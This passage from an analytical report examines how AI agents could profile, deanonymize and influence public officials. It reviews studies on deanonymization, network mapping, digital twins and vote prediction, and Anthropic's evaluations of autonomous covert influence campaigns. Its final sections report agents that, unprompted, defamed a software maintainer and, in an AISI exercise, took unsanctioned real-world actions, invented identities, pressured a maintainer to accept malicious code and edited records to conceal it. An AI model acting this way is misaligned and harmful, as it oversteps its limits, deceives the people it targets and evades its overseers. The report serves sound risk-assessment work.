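The celebrities in the study by Du and colleagues are the closest to public figures in any of these tests. The researchers masked the names, places and organisations in the tweets, and AutoProfiler still got 86% of attributes right, compared with 90% for a group of doctoral students. But GPT-4 graded the celebrities' profiles using what it already knew about them, and a model may miss errors made by another copy of itself. The researchers estimated that a person would take about an hour per profile and cost 50 times as much as AutoProfiler.

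All of these tests ran on models released in 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what an agent can do now.

### Putting a name to an anonymous account

An agent can quickly expand its profile of a named person if it can link that person to accounts kept under another name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a description of each user. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and mostly declined to guess for the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. These users had never tried to hide their identities, and the researchers acknowledge that people who do would be harder to identify.

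A campaign targeting an official would usually know the person's name and want to find their account. Lermen and colleagues also tested this direction, searching about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for matches to 987 LinkedIn profiles. When they set the confidence threshold so that 99% of accepted matches were correct, their system found 45% of the people, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. Everyone in the test had an account to find, but a campaign looking for a judge's secret account wouldn't know whether one existed. If it didn't, any match would be false.

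Success also depends on how much a person writes. One test covered Reddit users who discussed films in two communities. With nine in ten of its guesses correct, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both communities and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on the supposedly anonymous search logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They picked 40 search histories with repeated references to the same places, jobs or interests, and the agent found 10 identities that they could confirm from public evidence. Attaching a name to a search history also links that person to any searches about illness, debt or a family crisis. In a separate test, one model linked records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, even though its task was an ordinary analysis that did not ask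 for anyone's identity.

The newest of these tests, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), used 822 invented interviews, each built from public details about a real person. The best five of 15 model set-ups each named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews, and two of those five used open-weight models. On a sample of 143 interviews that at least one set-up had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42% of the people and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95%. GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the pace of progress, but the gap is still very large.

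The models' own confidence labels were useful. For six of the set-ups, between 18% and 45% of all the names offered were right, compared with between 89% and 97% of those labelled high or very high confidence. However, a label doesn't mean the same thing in every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it chose "very high" and 44% of the time when it chose "high". Wen and Li also found that when the right name appeared in the search results and the model still missed it, the model named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

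### What changes when the person is an official?

Much of what a profiler would want to know about a legislator is already public: votes, speeches, donors and, in some places, meeting diaries. Lobbyists and party researchers study all of it, and products such as Quorum's turn some of it into briefings. An agent therefore probably adds little to what a well-funded opponent could already learn about a senior politician. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared an agent's profile of an official with a lobbyist's file.

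Profiles of officials could be more or less accurate than profiles of private individuals. A minister has a title, an official biography and plenty of press coverage, which should reduce confusion with people of the same name. Wen and Li found that when the right person appeared in the search results, the models identified them 91% of the time. However, staff often write a politician's posts and speeches, so software that infers temperament or tastes from these texts may describe the staff instead of the politician. Neither effect has been measured.

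The evidence that agents lower the cost of profiling is stronger. Measured prices for a full profile range from $0.16 to $3, though the people profiled were not officials. If the same prices held for officials, profiles of 10,000 councillors, legislative aides and agency staff would cost between $1,600 and $30,000. Human researchers spending an hour on each would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's full-time work. States and large companies could always spend that hour on each of the few dozen people who matter most to a decision, and GoLaxy claimed to have files on 117 members of Congress. But the time was rarely worth spending on junior officials, such as the deputy clerk of a planning committee.

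Cheap profiles of junior people may contain little information, however. Du and colleagues say that AutoProfiler works less well on people who post little, which fits the lobbyist Rob LeForte's remark that much about parliamentary staff never appears online. But information about a person who posts nothing can still appear online. Chen and colleagues found much of their material on university and academic sites, and three-quarters of their volunteers discovered something that others had published without their consent. Council minutes and local newspapers may contain similar information about a local official, but it is unknown how complete a profile of a typical aide would be.

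Private life is the area where an agent could add most to the public record. One volunteer in the same study had posted about cafés and restaurants. No single post was sensitive, but the system used the places and times to infer a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of this and was shocked. This is a single measured case, but extending it to officials is a modest inference, since they and their families also post about restaurants. Hostile states already want this kind of material. Casoria and Romano list an Iranian hacking group, APT42, that studies the online profiles and behaviour of political figures and wins their trust by posing as journalists or researchers.

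How much the errors matter depends on what the profile is for. A lobbyist has good reason to check every line, because congratulating a legislator on the wrong child's graduation would spoil the meeting. Someone approaching 200 aides in the hope that three will answer can tolerate many mistakes. A smear campaign can also succeed despite mistakes, because its claims only need to be plausible. If an agent wrongly ties an anonymous account to a judge, the judge has to prove that the account belongs to somebody else.

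## Can an agent map an official's network and predict decisions?

An agent can roughly map an official's professional contacts from public records, and language models can predict most recorded votes. Both abilities are less useful to a campaign than they sound, because the map leaves out private relationships and the party's expected vote usually predicts the official's vote about as well as a model does.

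### Building a map from public records

A network map shows people and organisations and the ties between them. Committee lists show who sits together, and bills show who sponsors them together. Donation filings link politicians to donors, and career histories link people who have worked for the same employer. Where officials must publish their meetings, the register shows which lobbyists they met. The software matches names across these records, draws a line for each tie and can give more weight to ties that recur.

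Records like these make some relationships look closer than they are. A rule that links every pair of members on a committee adds 190 ties for a committee of 20, some of them between people who never speak.

Researchers mapped officials' networks before they had language models. *Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) reviews systems that linked legislators through co-sponsored bills, donors and lobbying, and points out that these could use only the relationships their designers had defined. A language model can also read ordinary prose and identify the kind of relationship it describes, which a program that only counts how often two names appear together cannot do. For example, the model might find in a local newspaper that one person ran another's first campaign, or that the two fell out over a planning decision.

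In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Yang and Helbing (2026) used language models to turn the records of Swiss lawmakers from 2003 to 2023 into knowledge graphs that store facts as links between policies, the groups a policy addresses, decisions and documents. An agent that consults the graph can trace a lawmaker's position to a specific speech or vote. This helps with checking claims, but the graph shows what lawmakers did about an issue, not whom they trust.

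More information about an official's ties does not always improve predictions. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5 could place 225 members of the Swiss National Council on a left–right scale, compared with scores calculated from 1,000 votes. With three solved examples and no network information, the average error was 0.61. Adding a summary of each member's party, committees and other affiliations reduced it to 0.58. Adding the bills each member had sponsored or co-sponsored instead raised it to between 0.62 and 0.68, probably because the model could not make good use of so much interconnected information.

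Political staff already use software to follow alliances. In November 2026, the Washington Sun reported that a staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the US House of Representatives, had built a program called Caucus Pulse, largely with Claude. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the program processed 114,647 posts on X from about six weeks, mostly by House members and journalists. It tracked Democratic factions and logged which members defended Jeffries against racist attacks. One of its memos advised holding hearings on AI "rather than a bill". Jeffries' office said he did not know about the program and never used its material. Posts on X show which side members take in public, so a map built from them is more useful for identifying factions than confidants.

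### Finding the go-between

A map with thousands of ties needs some way of picking out the people who connect the others. One standard measure is betweenness centrality, the number of shortest paths between other people that run through a given person. Where two people have several equally short paths between them, the person in the middle gets credit only for a share. For a person *v*, the formula is:

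B(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

The sum covers every pair of other people, *s* and *t*. The bottom of the fraction is the number of shortest paths between them, and the top is the number of those paths that pass through *v*.

A hypothetical network has five people: an official, the official's chief of staff, an aide, a donor and a former colleague. According to public records, the chief of staff knows the other four, who don't know each other. Those four form six pairs, and the only path between the two people in each pair runs through the chief of staff, so the chief of staff has a betweenness of 6 and everyone else has zero.

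Suppose the official and the former colleague are old friends who hike together, which no record mentions. They don't need a go-between, so the chief of staff's true score is 5. If the donor also had a direct line to the official, that pair wouldn't need a go-between either. The donor and the former colleague could then reach each other by two equally short routes, one through the chief of staff and one through the official, who would each get half a point. The chief of staff's total would fall to 3.5.

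The missing friendship may be the most important fact in the network, even though the first correction is small, from 6 to 5, and the chief of staff still has the highest score by far. A campaign that relied on the public map would send every request through the chief of staff, while a rival who knew about the hikes could ask the former colleague to raise the matter directly. Maps built from public data are weakest on these private ties, which are part of what clients pay lobbyists for.

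Even a complete map of an official's network would show only who can reach whom. A diary secretary may have a very high score because every meeting request goes through them, yet have no say in the official's decisions. To find out whose advice counts, a campaign needs someone who has watched the official make decisions.

Some outsiders try to buy that kind of knowledge. In the winter of 2025–26, a man who called himself Chris Chen offered an aide on a US House committee $10,000 or more to talk by phone every other week about the committee's work. The New York Times reported the approach, and the House Select Committee on China excerpted the article in a press release, *Moolenaar* (2026).

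### Simulated officials

A digital twin is a software model of a real thing that takes in new data about it, predicts its behaviour and helps people decide what to do. Engineers build them for factories and wind farms. In July 2026 Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, said that "the Chinese government has already deployed digital twins of every member of Congress". The quotation comes from *GOP Rep* (C0RI0LANUS, 2026), a post on the discussion site Drudge Retort that links to The Hill's report of the speech.

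Cammack offered no evidence for her allegation, as Garely noted in *Has China cloned your congressman?*, a Spectator comment piece. The leaked GoLaxy files describe data profiles of US lawmakers, but a profile is a file of facts, not a system that answers questions. The allegation is still technically plausible because academics have published something close to what she described.

In an early attempt, *Simulating The U.S. Senate*, Baker and Azher (2024) created agents for individual members of the Senate Intelligence Committee and had them debate. The agents argued realistically and sometimes reached bipartisan solutions. But a realistic debate is weak evidence about real senators, because language models can write convincing dialogue for anyone.

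Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, went further and compared their simulated members with real votes. They collected over three million posts from the official Twitter accounts of members of Congress. ChatGPT wrote 20 questions about each bill, and a small language model, Llama 3 8B, answered them in the style of each member, using the most relevant of that member's earlier posts. The researchers then placed members with similar answers close together on a chart and predicted each member's vote from the votes of the members closest to them.

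The median accuracy over 13 bills was 87%, compared with 62% when the researchers used the old posts without the simulated answers. But the method needed most members' votes on a bill to predict the rest, so it could not make predictions before voting began. The 87% figure also slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because it uses whichever of five settings worked best for each bill.

The simulated members also wrote passable posts. For 16 of 100 members, a simple statistical classifier was no better at separating the model's posts from real ones than at separating two batches of real posts. The 2025 paper concluded that the system reasonably satisfied the definition of a digital twin. *Toward A Digital Twin of U.S. Congress* (Helm, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the version published in July 2026, claims only that the system "moves towards satisfying" the definition.

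The part of most interest to a lobbyist is the "flip score", which estimates how likely a senator is to break with the party after the House has voted on a bill. The method finds the House member from the same party who crossed party lines and whose simulated answers were closest to the senator's. The smaller the distance, the higher the score:

flip score = 1 / distance to the nearest party rebel in the House

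Helm and colleagues suggest that activists and lobbyists spend more of their effort on senators with high scores. Senators with higher scores broke ranks more often, but the test covered only four bills, and on one of them the Senate voted the day after the House. The scores are a promising way to rank senators, but this is too little evidence to show that they would work on the next bill.

Gudiño and colleagues had simulated members of the same Swiss party discuss twelve proposals that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026, and draft a joint statement on each. The statements often covered more of the range of views within the party than its official communications did, mainly for parties of the left and centre. A party could use these simulations to understand its own members or to look for splits in an opposing party.

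### Do the models beat the party line?

In the US Congress, all but a few members side with their party on at least 90% of the votes that divide the two parties, according to *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026). Anyone who knows what each party wants can therefore predict most members' votes on these bills without knowing anything else about the members. A model that predicts 90% of votes correctly may be no more accurate than simply assuming that members vote with their party.

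Li and colleagues report 91% to 92% accuracy on US House votes for the best version of their system, but do not compare it with the accuracy of assuming that every member follows the party line. The system gives each simulated member a profile and 20 past votes. Simulated leaders vote first, and the other members learn the result before they vote. Without this step, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 80.7%, while removing all information about members' constituencies lowered it by less than one percentage point. Much of the system's accuracy seems to come from simulated members following their leaders.

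The European Parliament is a harder test, because members belong to both a national party and a European group, and the two may disagree. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) gave five models a debate topic and a member's speech, and asked how the member would vote. The models were right 67% to 84% of the time, on a set with equal numbers of votes for and against. Predicting that members would vote with the majority of their group on that particular item was more accurate than any of the models, at 88%, while predicting that they would vote the way their group usually voted was right 65% of the time.

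That second rule relies on the result of the vote, so it is not a real forecast, though a lobbyist can often learn a group's line in advance by asking. The models were helped by a speech in which the member had often already taken a side. When Yang and colleagues supplied only the topic and the member's gender, the accuracy of two of the models dropped to about 50%, no better than chance. Even with the speech, GPT-4o sometimes took sarcasm literally or mistook a complaint about how a policy was working for opposition to it.

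Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, tested how well models could predict 27,770 individual votes from 2024. They gave the models a description of each member and a set of anonymous speeches from the debate. The best model scored 0.793 on weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. Always guessing the most common vote scored 0.666.

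Detailed profiles improved predictions surprisingly little. In a test on a smaller model, a member's name and national party gave a score of 0.722, and adding age, gender, birthplace, country and European group raised it only to 0.728. The larger models did slightly worse with a summary of the member's Wikipedia page than with a short list of attributes. Once an agent knows a person's party, most of what else it could find about them seems redundant, at least for predicting votes.

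| Study | What the model predicted | Model's result | Simple rule's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Left–right position of 225 Swiss members | Average error 0.58 | Party's average position: error 0.30 |
| Yang and colleagues | European Parliament votes, for or against | 67% to 84% correct | Group's usual vote: 65%; group's majority on that item: 88% |
| Kreutner and colleagues | European Parliament votes, including abstentions | F1 of 0.793 | Most common vote: F1 of 0.666 |
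| Helm and colleagues | Votes on 13 US bills | 87% correct (median) | Party line: better on some bills, worse on others |
| Li and colleagues | US House votes, including abstentions | 91% to 92% correct | Not reported |

The Swiss comparison gives the simple rule an advantage, because the party averages came from the same scores that the model had to predict. But votes in the Swiss chamber are public, so a campaign could calculate the averages too.

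### Unusual votes

People running an influence campaign most need to find the few legislators who might vote against their party, so overall accuracy is the wrong measure for them. Suppose that 95 of 100 legislators follow their party and five rebel. Predicting the party line for everyone is 95% accurate but finds none of the rebels. A model that flags ten likely rebels, three of them correctly, is only 91% accurate, because it wrongly flags seven loyal members and misses two rebels. A lobbyist would still much prefer the second prediction, because it narrows 100 legislators to ten and includes three of the five rebels.

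Helm and colleagues come closest to providing such a list, and their method predicted votes better than the party line did on bills where the party line was a poor guide. Kreutner and colleagues had less success with European votes. Their best model almost never predicted an abstention, though members often abstain when their national party and European group conflict. For the centre-left and liberal groups, most of the model's errors seem to have been on members who voted against their group. The model was least accurate on the far-left and far-right groups, where it often got the group's own position wrong.

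These vote tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones would probably read speeches better, but they would still lack whatever a member said only in private. Many important decisions also leave no individual record. In the mining bill example, the charity needs to know whether the committee's chair will schedule a vote before the recess, and a model trained or tested on roll calls offers little evidence about that. Such a model also offers little evidence about most choices by ministers, regulators and civil servants.

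Predicting a decision is also easier than working out what would change it. Garely imagines diplomats rehearsing a negotiation against a simulated opponent, and intelligence services testing which threats would work. An experiment by Kreutner and colleagues gives a reason to doubt such rehearsals. They replaced the real debate speeches with invented ones arguing the opposite case and had the simulated members vote again. Members from the centre and centre-left mostly kept their positions, while those from the far left and the right changed their votes much more often.

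The researchers think the model had trouble maintaining views that differed from its default, which was close to the centre-left, though they caution that the invented speeches may also have differed in length and style. If they are right, a campaign that tested its arguments on simulated hardliners would find them far easier to persuade than real ones.

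## Can an agent run a whole campaign by itself?

In simulation, the strongest models can run a covert social media campaign for several weeks with very little human help. Nobody yet knows whether such a campaign would work on real people. The main test concerns voters and the general public, not officials.

Running a whole campaign is harder than doing each part separately. An agent that can profile a legislator and predict a vote still has to turn the results into a plan, carry it out over weeks and recover when a step fails. The tests of profiling and vote prediction each covered one skill, so they offer little evidence about whether an agent can run a whole campaign.

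### Anthropic's simulated campaign

Anthropic tests whether its new models can run a full influence campaign lasting several weeks. A harness connects the model to several simulated social media platforms and gives it tools to create or acquire accounts, post, and track how posts perform. The environment bans accounts and limits how fast the model can act, much as real platforms do, so the model has to adapt to keep the campaign going.

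Anthropic uses two scenarios. In the voter suppression scenario, the model runs an astroturfing campaign to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the domestic polarisation scenario, it looks for divisions between demographic groups and inflames them with emotional messages suited to each group's culture.

Each scenario has three difficulty levels, which differ in the number of personas, the set of platforms and the length of the campaign. The model attempts each level eight times, for 48 runs across the two scenarios. Each run receives a mark out of 32 based on a rubric, and Anthropic publishes the median of the eight runs at the hardest level.

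The test uses helpful-only models, so the scores measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. The fully trained versions refused both tasks.

According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary, the test first appeared in April 2026 in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview. That version already had simulated moderators and users who pushed back.

In July, with the release of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic made the test much harder. The model now had to find a phone number and an email address to open an account. It could read the replies to its own posts, and in some runs the operator changed the campaign's objective halfway through. Anthropic also rewrote the rubric and raised the number of attempts at each level from three to eight, so results from before July can't be compared with later ones.

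The change of objective matters most for political work. In the mining bill example, the charity might start by asking for a vote before the recess, learn that the chair has ruled it out, and ask for a public hearing instead. An agent that could only follow its original plan would keep asking for the vote.

### How little supervision counts as autonomous?

Anthropic judges the results against two levels of capability set out in its Frontier Compliance Framework. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps, such as opening accounts and scheduling posts, in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors.

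Tier 2 is much more demanding. The model must be able to run deceptive operations from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships on its own, exploit the resulting trust, and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

Whether a campaign meets the 10% limit depends heavily on what counts as oversight. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a campaign and a person makes 20 decisions, such as the goal, the budget and the main message. By number of actions, human oversight is about 4%, which is within the limit. But those 20 decisions may determine most of what the campaign does. If the person also reads every post before the agent publishes it, oversight covers nearly everything the public sees, even though the person may change almost nothing.

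In the UAE-linked operation, Claude did work that would once have needed a team, which is close to the idea behind Tier 1. But people set the mission and paid for the fake influencers, so it was far from a campaign that an agent runs by itself.

### Close to full marks

In September 2026, the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 for voter suppression and 28.5 for polarisation. Fable 5.1, which the public can use, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards. The table also shows the models that Anthropic tested under the July method.

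| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (median, out of 32) | Domestic polarisation (median, out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored 5.5 points higher than Mythos 5 in one scenario and 5 points higher in the other. Opus 5 had improved on Opus 4.8 by only 2.5 and 2 points. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed it above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1, so two models had reached roughly Mythos 5.1's level within a month.

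Anthropic published only median scores, which can hide unreliable performance. If a model's eight runs scored 12, 20, 28, 29, 30, 31, 31 and 32, its median would be 29.5, the same as Mythos 5.1's, even though one run in eight had gone badly wrong. An operator who can start again with new accounts may not mind an occasional failure, but a foreign ministry that would be embarrassed by exposure might mind a great deal, and would want to know the worst score as well as the median.

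### Why Anthropic called the result inconclusive

Mythos 5.1's scores fell within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. For two reasons, Anthropic still classified Tier 2 as "inconclusive" for the model.

The test appears saturated, which means that the model scores so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate different levels of ability near the threshold. Claude also plays the people whom the campaign targets. Part of the definition of Tier 2 concerns effects on real people, such as whether someone comes to trust the model or still holds a changed belief some time later, and a test with simulated users can't establish those effects.

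A model that saturates an evaluation may be capable of much more than the evaluation tests, so saturation calls for a harder test and is not evidence that the model falls short of Tier 2. The use of simulated people is a better reason for doubt, because it leaves half of the definition almost untested. It seems fair to conclude that Mythos 5.1 can do the operational work of a campaign in this environment, but that its ability to build trust and change beliefs over time remains unproven.

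Simulated people may be too easy to influence, as the simulated hardliners in the experiment by Kreutner and colleagues seemed to be. Anthropic's simulated users might have the same problem, particularly when one Claude model plays the audience and another writes for it. But they could be harder to influence than people in some ways, for instance if they detect signs of machine writing that a busy reader would miss. Anthropic is developing a more realistic test.

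The recruitment effort in Syria and the impersonation of an Iranian activist provide a little evidence about real conversations. They show that a model can help start and sustain a deceptive conversation, but they don't show a lasting change of belief. In Syria, a human operator directed the work throughout.

Anthropic's threshold is also hard for outsiders to check, because the company does not state in its account of the results where the Tier 2 range begins. In July it judged that Opus 5 was "well below" what an autonomous operation would require and would need substantial human direction for many steps. Two months later it placed Mythos 5.1 in the Tier 2 range, although the two models' scores in the polarisation scenario differ by only 2.5 points.

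*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) review of Anthropic's November models, makes a similar complaint about the company's biological risk tests. Mowshowitz argues that the scores keep rising and that Anthropic should state what score would have crossed the threshold, a request that would be reasonable here too. Mowshowitz also describes Mythos 5.2 as moderately more capable than its predecessor, so the September scores may already understate what the company's best model can do.

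### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated platforms ban accounts and impose rate limits, but journalists, outside researchers, rival governments and disgruntled employees can also expose a real operation, even when its accounts have passed every automated check. A simulation could include some of these threats, but it is hard to set a realistic probability for a leak.

Distribution is another weakness. An agent that starts with new accounts has no audience. Even if it runs the campaign flawlessly, it may reach almost nobody, like the Chinese operators who targeted Takaichi.

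Other omissions make the test understate what a malicious group could do. Such a group could buy established accounts, pay a local fixer or have someone step in whenever the agent got stuck, rather than insist on full autonomy. A model that fell well short of Tier 2 could still help such a group a lot. For most practical purposes, how many people a campaign needs matters more than whether it can run without any.

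The known cases of misuse also provide little evidence about the strongest models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. With one exception, the operators used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the Fable or Mythos class. The modest autonomy in those cases may therefore be partly due to the models the operators had.

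### Teams of agents

In Anthropic's test, one model runs many personas. A campaign could instead give each persona its own agent, but the agents would then have to coordinate. Human operators traditionally coordinate accounts by writing schedules and assigning each account content to amplify.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) tested whether agents could run a campaign themselves. The researchers built a social network of 50 agents, with 10 acting as influence operators and 40 as ordinary users, and compared three ways of organising the operators. In the simplest, the operators shared a goal but were not told who else was working towards it. In the second, they were also told which accounts were their teammates. In the most organised, the operators discussed strategy and voted on it.

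The operators coordinated more when they were more organised. Their messages became more alike, they amplified each other closer together in time, and their hashtags spread faster among the ordinary users. But telling the operators who their teammates were had almost as much effect as letting them deliberate and vote.

This probably happens because agents that can recognise their allies repost each other and adopt each other's wording. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so a common message can emerge quickly without anyone planning it. If this holds outside the laboratory, an operator could replace much of a campaign's management with a list of account names.

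The experiment is weaker evidence about influence than about coordination. One in five accounts was an operator, whereas ten operators among 50,000 accounts would be one in 5,000. The ordinary users were also language models, which may adopt a repeated hashtag more readily than people would. The operators organised themselves, but the researchers gave them their goal.

*IO Factory* (2026), a simulation system from August, is designed to make experiments of this kind more informative. It is based on the premise that the same message can have different effects depending on its source, how often people see it and how much they trust the sender, so it records the phase of the campaign, what appeared in each simulated user's feed, where the content came from and how the user's attitudes changed.

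It also compares a campaign with an active baseline, a version of the simulation in which something else is happening, rather than with silence, because people may change their minds about a subject just from hearing more about it. Suppose simulated voters see 20 deceptive posts about the mining bill and their support for it falls by six points. If 20 honest posts from the bill's declared opponents lower support by five points, the deception accounts for only one point, but a comparison with silence would attribute all six to it.

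Both projects study public opinion, and neither simulation includes officials. Their findings about source and trust probably apply to officials too, since the committee's chair will give more weight to a letter from the anglers' club than to the same letter from a stranger.

### Why a campaign against officials is a different test

No published test appears to have had an agent run a complete campaign aimed at officials. The nearest precedent is a much narrower 2024 paper by Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, now titled *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*. It describes a testbed in which one language model plays a corporate lobbyist and another plays a critic. The testbed uses real bills and companies that those bills might affect.

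The lobbyist proposes an amendment that would benefit a particular company and words it to hide which one. The critic reads the amendment and tries to identify the company. When the lobbyist could revise its plan and try several wordings, its success rate at hiding the company rose by up to 40 percentage points. This kind of deception is hard to catch by checking facts because every sentence in the amendment can be true.

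This tests only drafting, which is one task within a campaign, and the critic was a model, not a committee lawyer with years of experience with such amendments. Current models would also be much stronger as both drafter and critic. Unlike Anthropic's scenarios, though, the test measures whether a text can mislead a careful reader who is deciding what goes into a law.

High scores in Anthropic's test may not carry over to campaigns aimed at officials, which fail in different ways. Suppose a platform has a 20% chance of catching each account, independently of the others. A campaign with 50 personas would lose about ten and continue with the rest. The consultancy in the mining bill example has only one sham association, so a 20% chance of exposure is a 20% chance of losing the whole campaign. Exposure might also leave the chair more sympathetic to the bill than before. An agent that has learned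 to treat bans as routine would take far too many risks with a committee chair.

The agent would also get much less feedback from trying to persuade an official than from posting on social media, where it can compare versions of a post. If 2% of readers share one version and 3% share another, the agent needs roughly 3,800 readers of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A popular account can reach that many in an afternoon. A committee chair is one person, who may never reply, and silence could mean that the argument failed, that an assistant deleted the email or that the chair agrees but can't say so.

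In other respects, officials are easier targets. The agent does not need an audience, and social media moderators would not see a campaign of a dozen well-written emails and a phone call.

Such a campaign mostly needs the interpersonal skills in Tier 2: building a relationship, earning trust and shifting someone's view without their noticing. A fake researcher who accurately and promptly answers an adviser's questions about metal prices for three months might do more for the mine's owners than a thousand fake accounts. Anthropic has less evidence on these interpersonal skills than on any other part of Tier 2.

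A useful test would therefore need human participants, such as former legislative staff who agree to take part. Over several weeks, they could receive messages from an agent and a professional lobbyist, without knowing which was which, and then decide on an invented bill. Researchers could count how often the agent and the lobbyist each got a reply or changed the decision, and how often the staff noticed a deception. A few dozen participants would give only rough results, but these would be direct evidence about officials, unlike the 48 runs against simulated voters.

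## Would an agent target someone without being told to?

Agents have pressured people without being told to, once in a government test and probably once on the open internet. Both times, the agent was trying to get a maintainer of free software to accept its code. That maintainer was the main target, and neither agent approached an official.

A campaign can start in three ways. A person can order it, as in the state-run operations. A person can also give the agent an innocent goal, and the agent can choose pressure as a way to reach it. In the mining bill example, the charity might ask only for a vote before the recess, and the agent might find out that the chair's adviser is in debt and hint at this in an email. Or the agent can pursue an aim that nobody gave it, for example by using the charity's mailbox to argue for weaker controls on AI. The adviser can't tell from an email which of these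 is happening. Finding out requires checking the agent's instructions and the record of what it did.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh closed a code submission from an agent called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library that people download about 130 million times a month. The project requires each contribution to involve a human who understands the code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the open-source software that *ASTELD* rates as highly autonomous.

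*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes how the agent then went through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the web for personal information and published a long post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. The agent invented some of the details. In a second post, it listed what it had learned from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". This was a small influence campaign against a decision-maker, in which the agent profiled him, formed a theory of his motives and tried to put public pressure on him.

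The campaign failed, and the maintainers later decided that the proposed speed-up was too fragile to be worthwhile. The agent apologised and went on submitting code to other projects. But by Shambaugh's informal count, about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. As the target of the attack, he had little reason to exaggerate that number. The news site Ars Technica then published a story containing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and had to retract it.

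The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator had told the agent to find software projects, write code and submit it, and otherwise sent short messages such as "Respond how you want." The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards. The agent switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

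The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. It also included an instruction not to "be an asshole", but this did not prevent the attack on Shambaugh. The agent could edit the file, so it is unclear who wrote each line. Nobody is known to have told the agent to attack Shambaugh, but its instructions encouraged confrontation, so its goal was not entirely innocent.

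Shambaugh found that the agent had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could still have ordered the attack with one instruction during those eight hours. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that Shambaugh later put the chance that a human had posed as the agent at 5%. It also reports that the operator deleted the machine the agent ran on, so outsiders can't check the agent's internal records.

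404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* expresses more doubt about agents in general, because much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for them, came from humans pretending to be AI. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) still uses the word "allegedly". The operator had an obvious motive to deny giving the order, so the denial is weak evidence. The personality file and the activity log are better evidence, and together they make it likely that the agent chose the attack itself.

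### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has firmer evidence because it had records of the agents' runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs.

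In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages to real people to persuade them to run its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it said that in several cases the attempt nearly succeeded.

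Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, so these rates don't show how often either model would misbehave in ordinary use. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

The conditions were also permissive. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it did not think models with safety training needed to be told. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that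 its actions were real.

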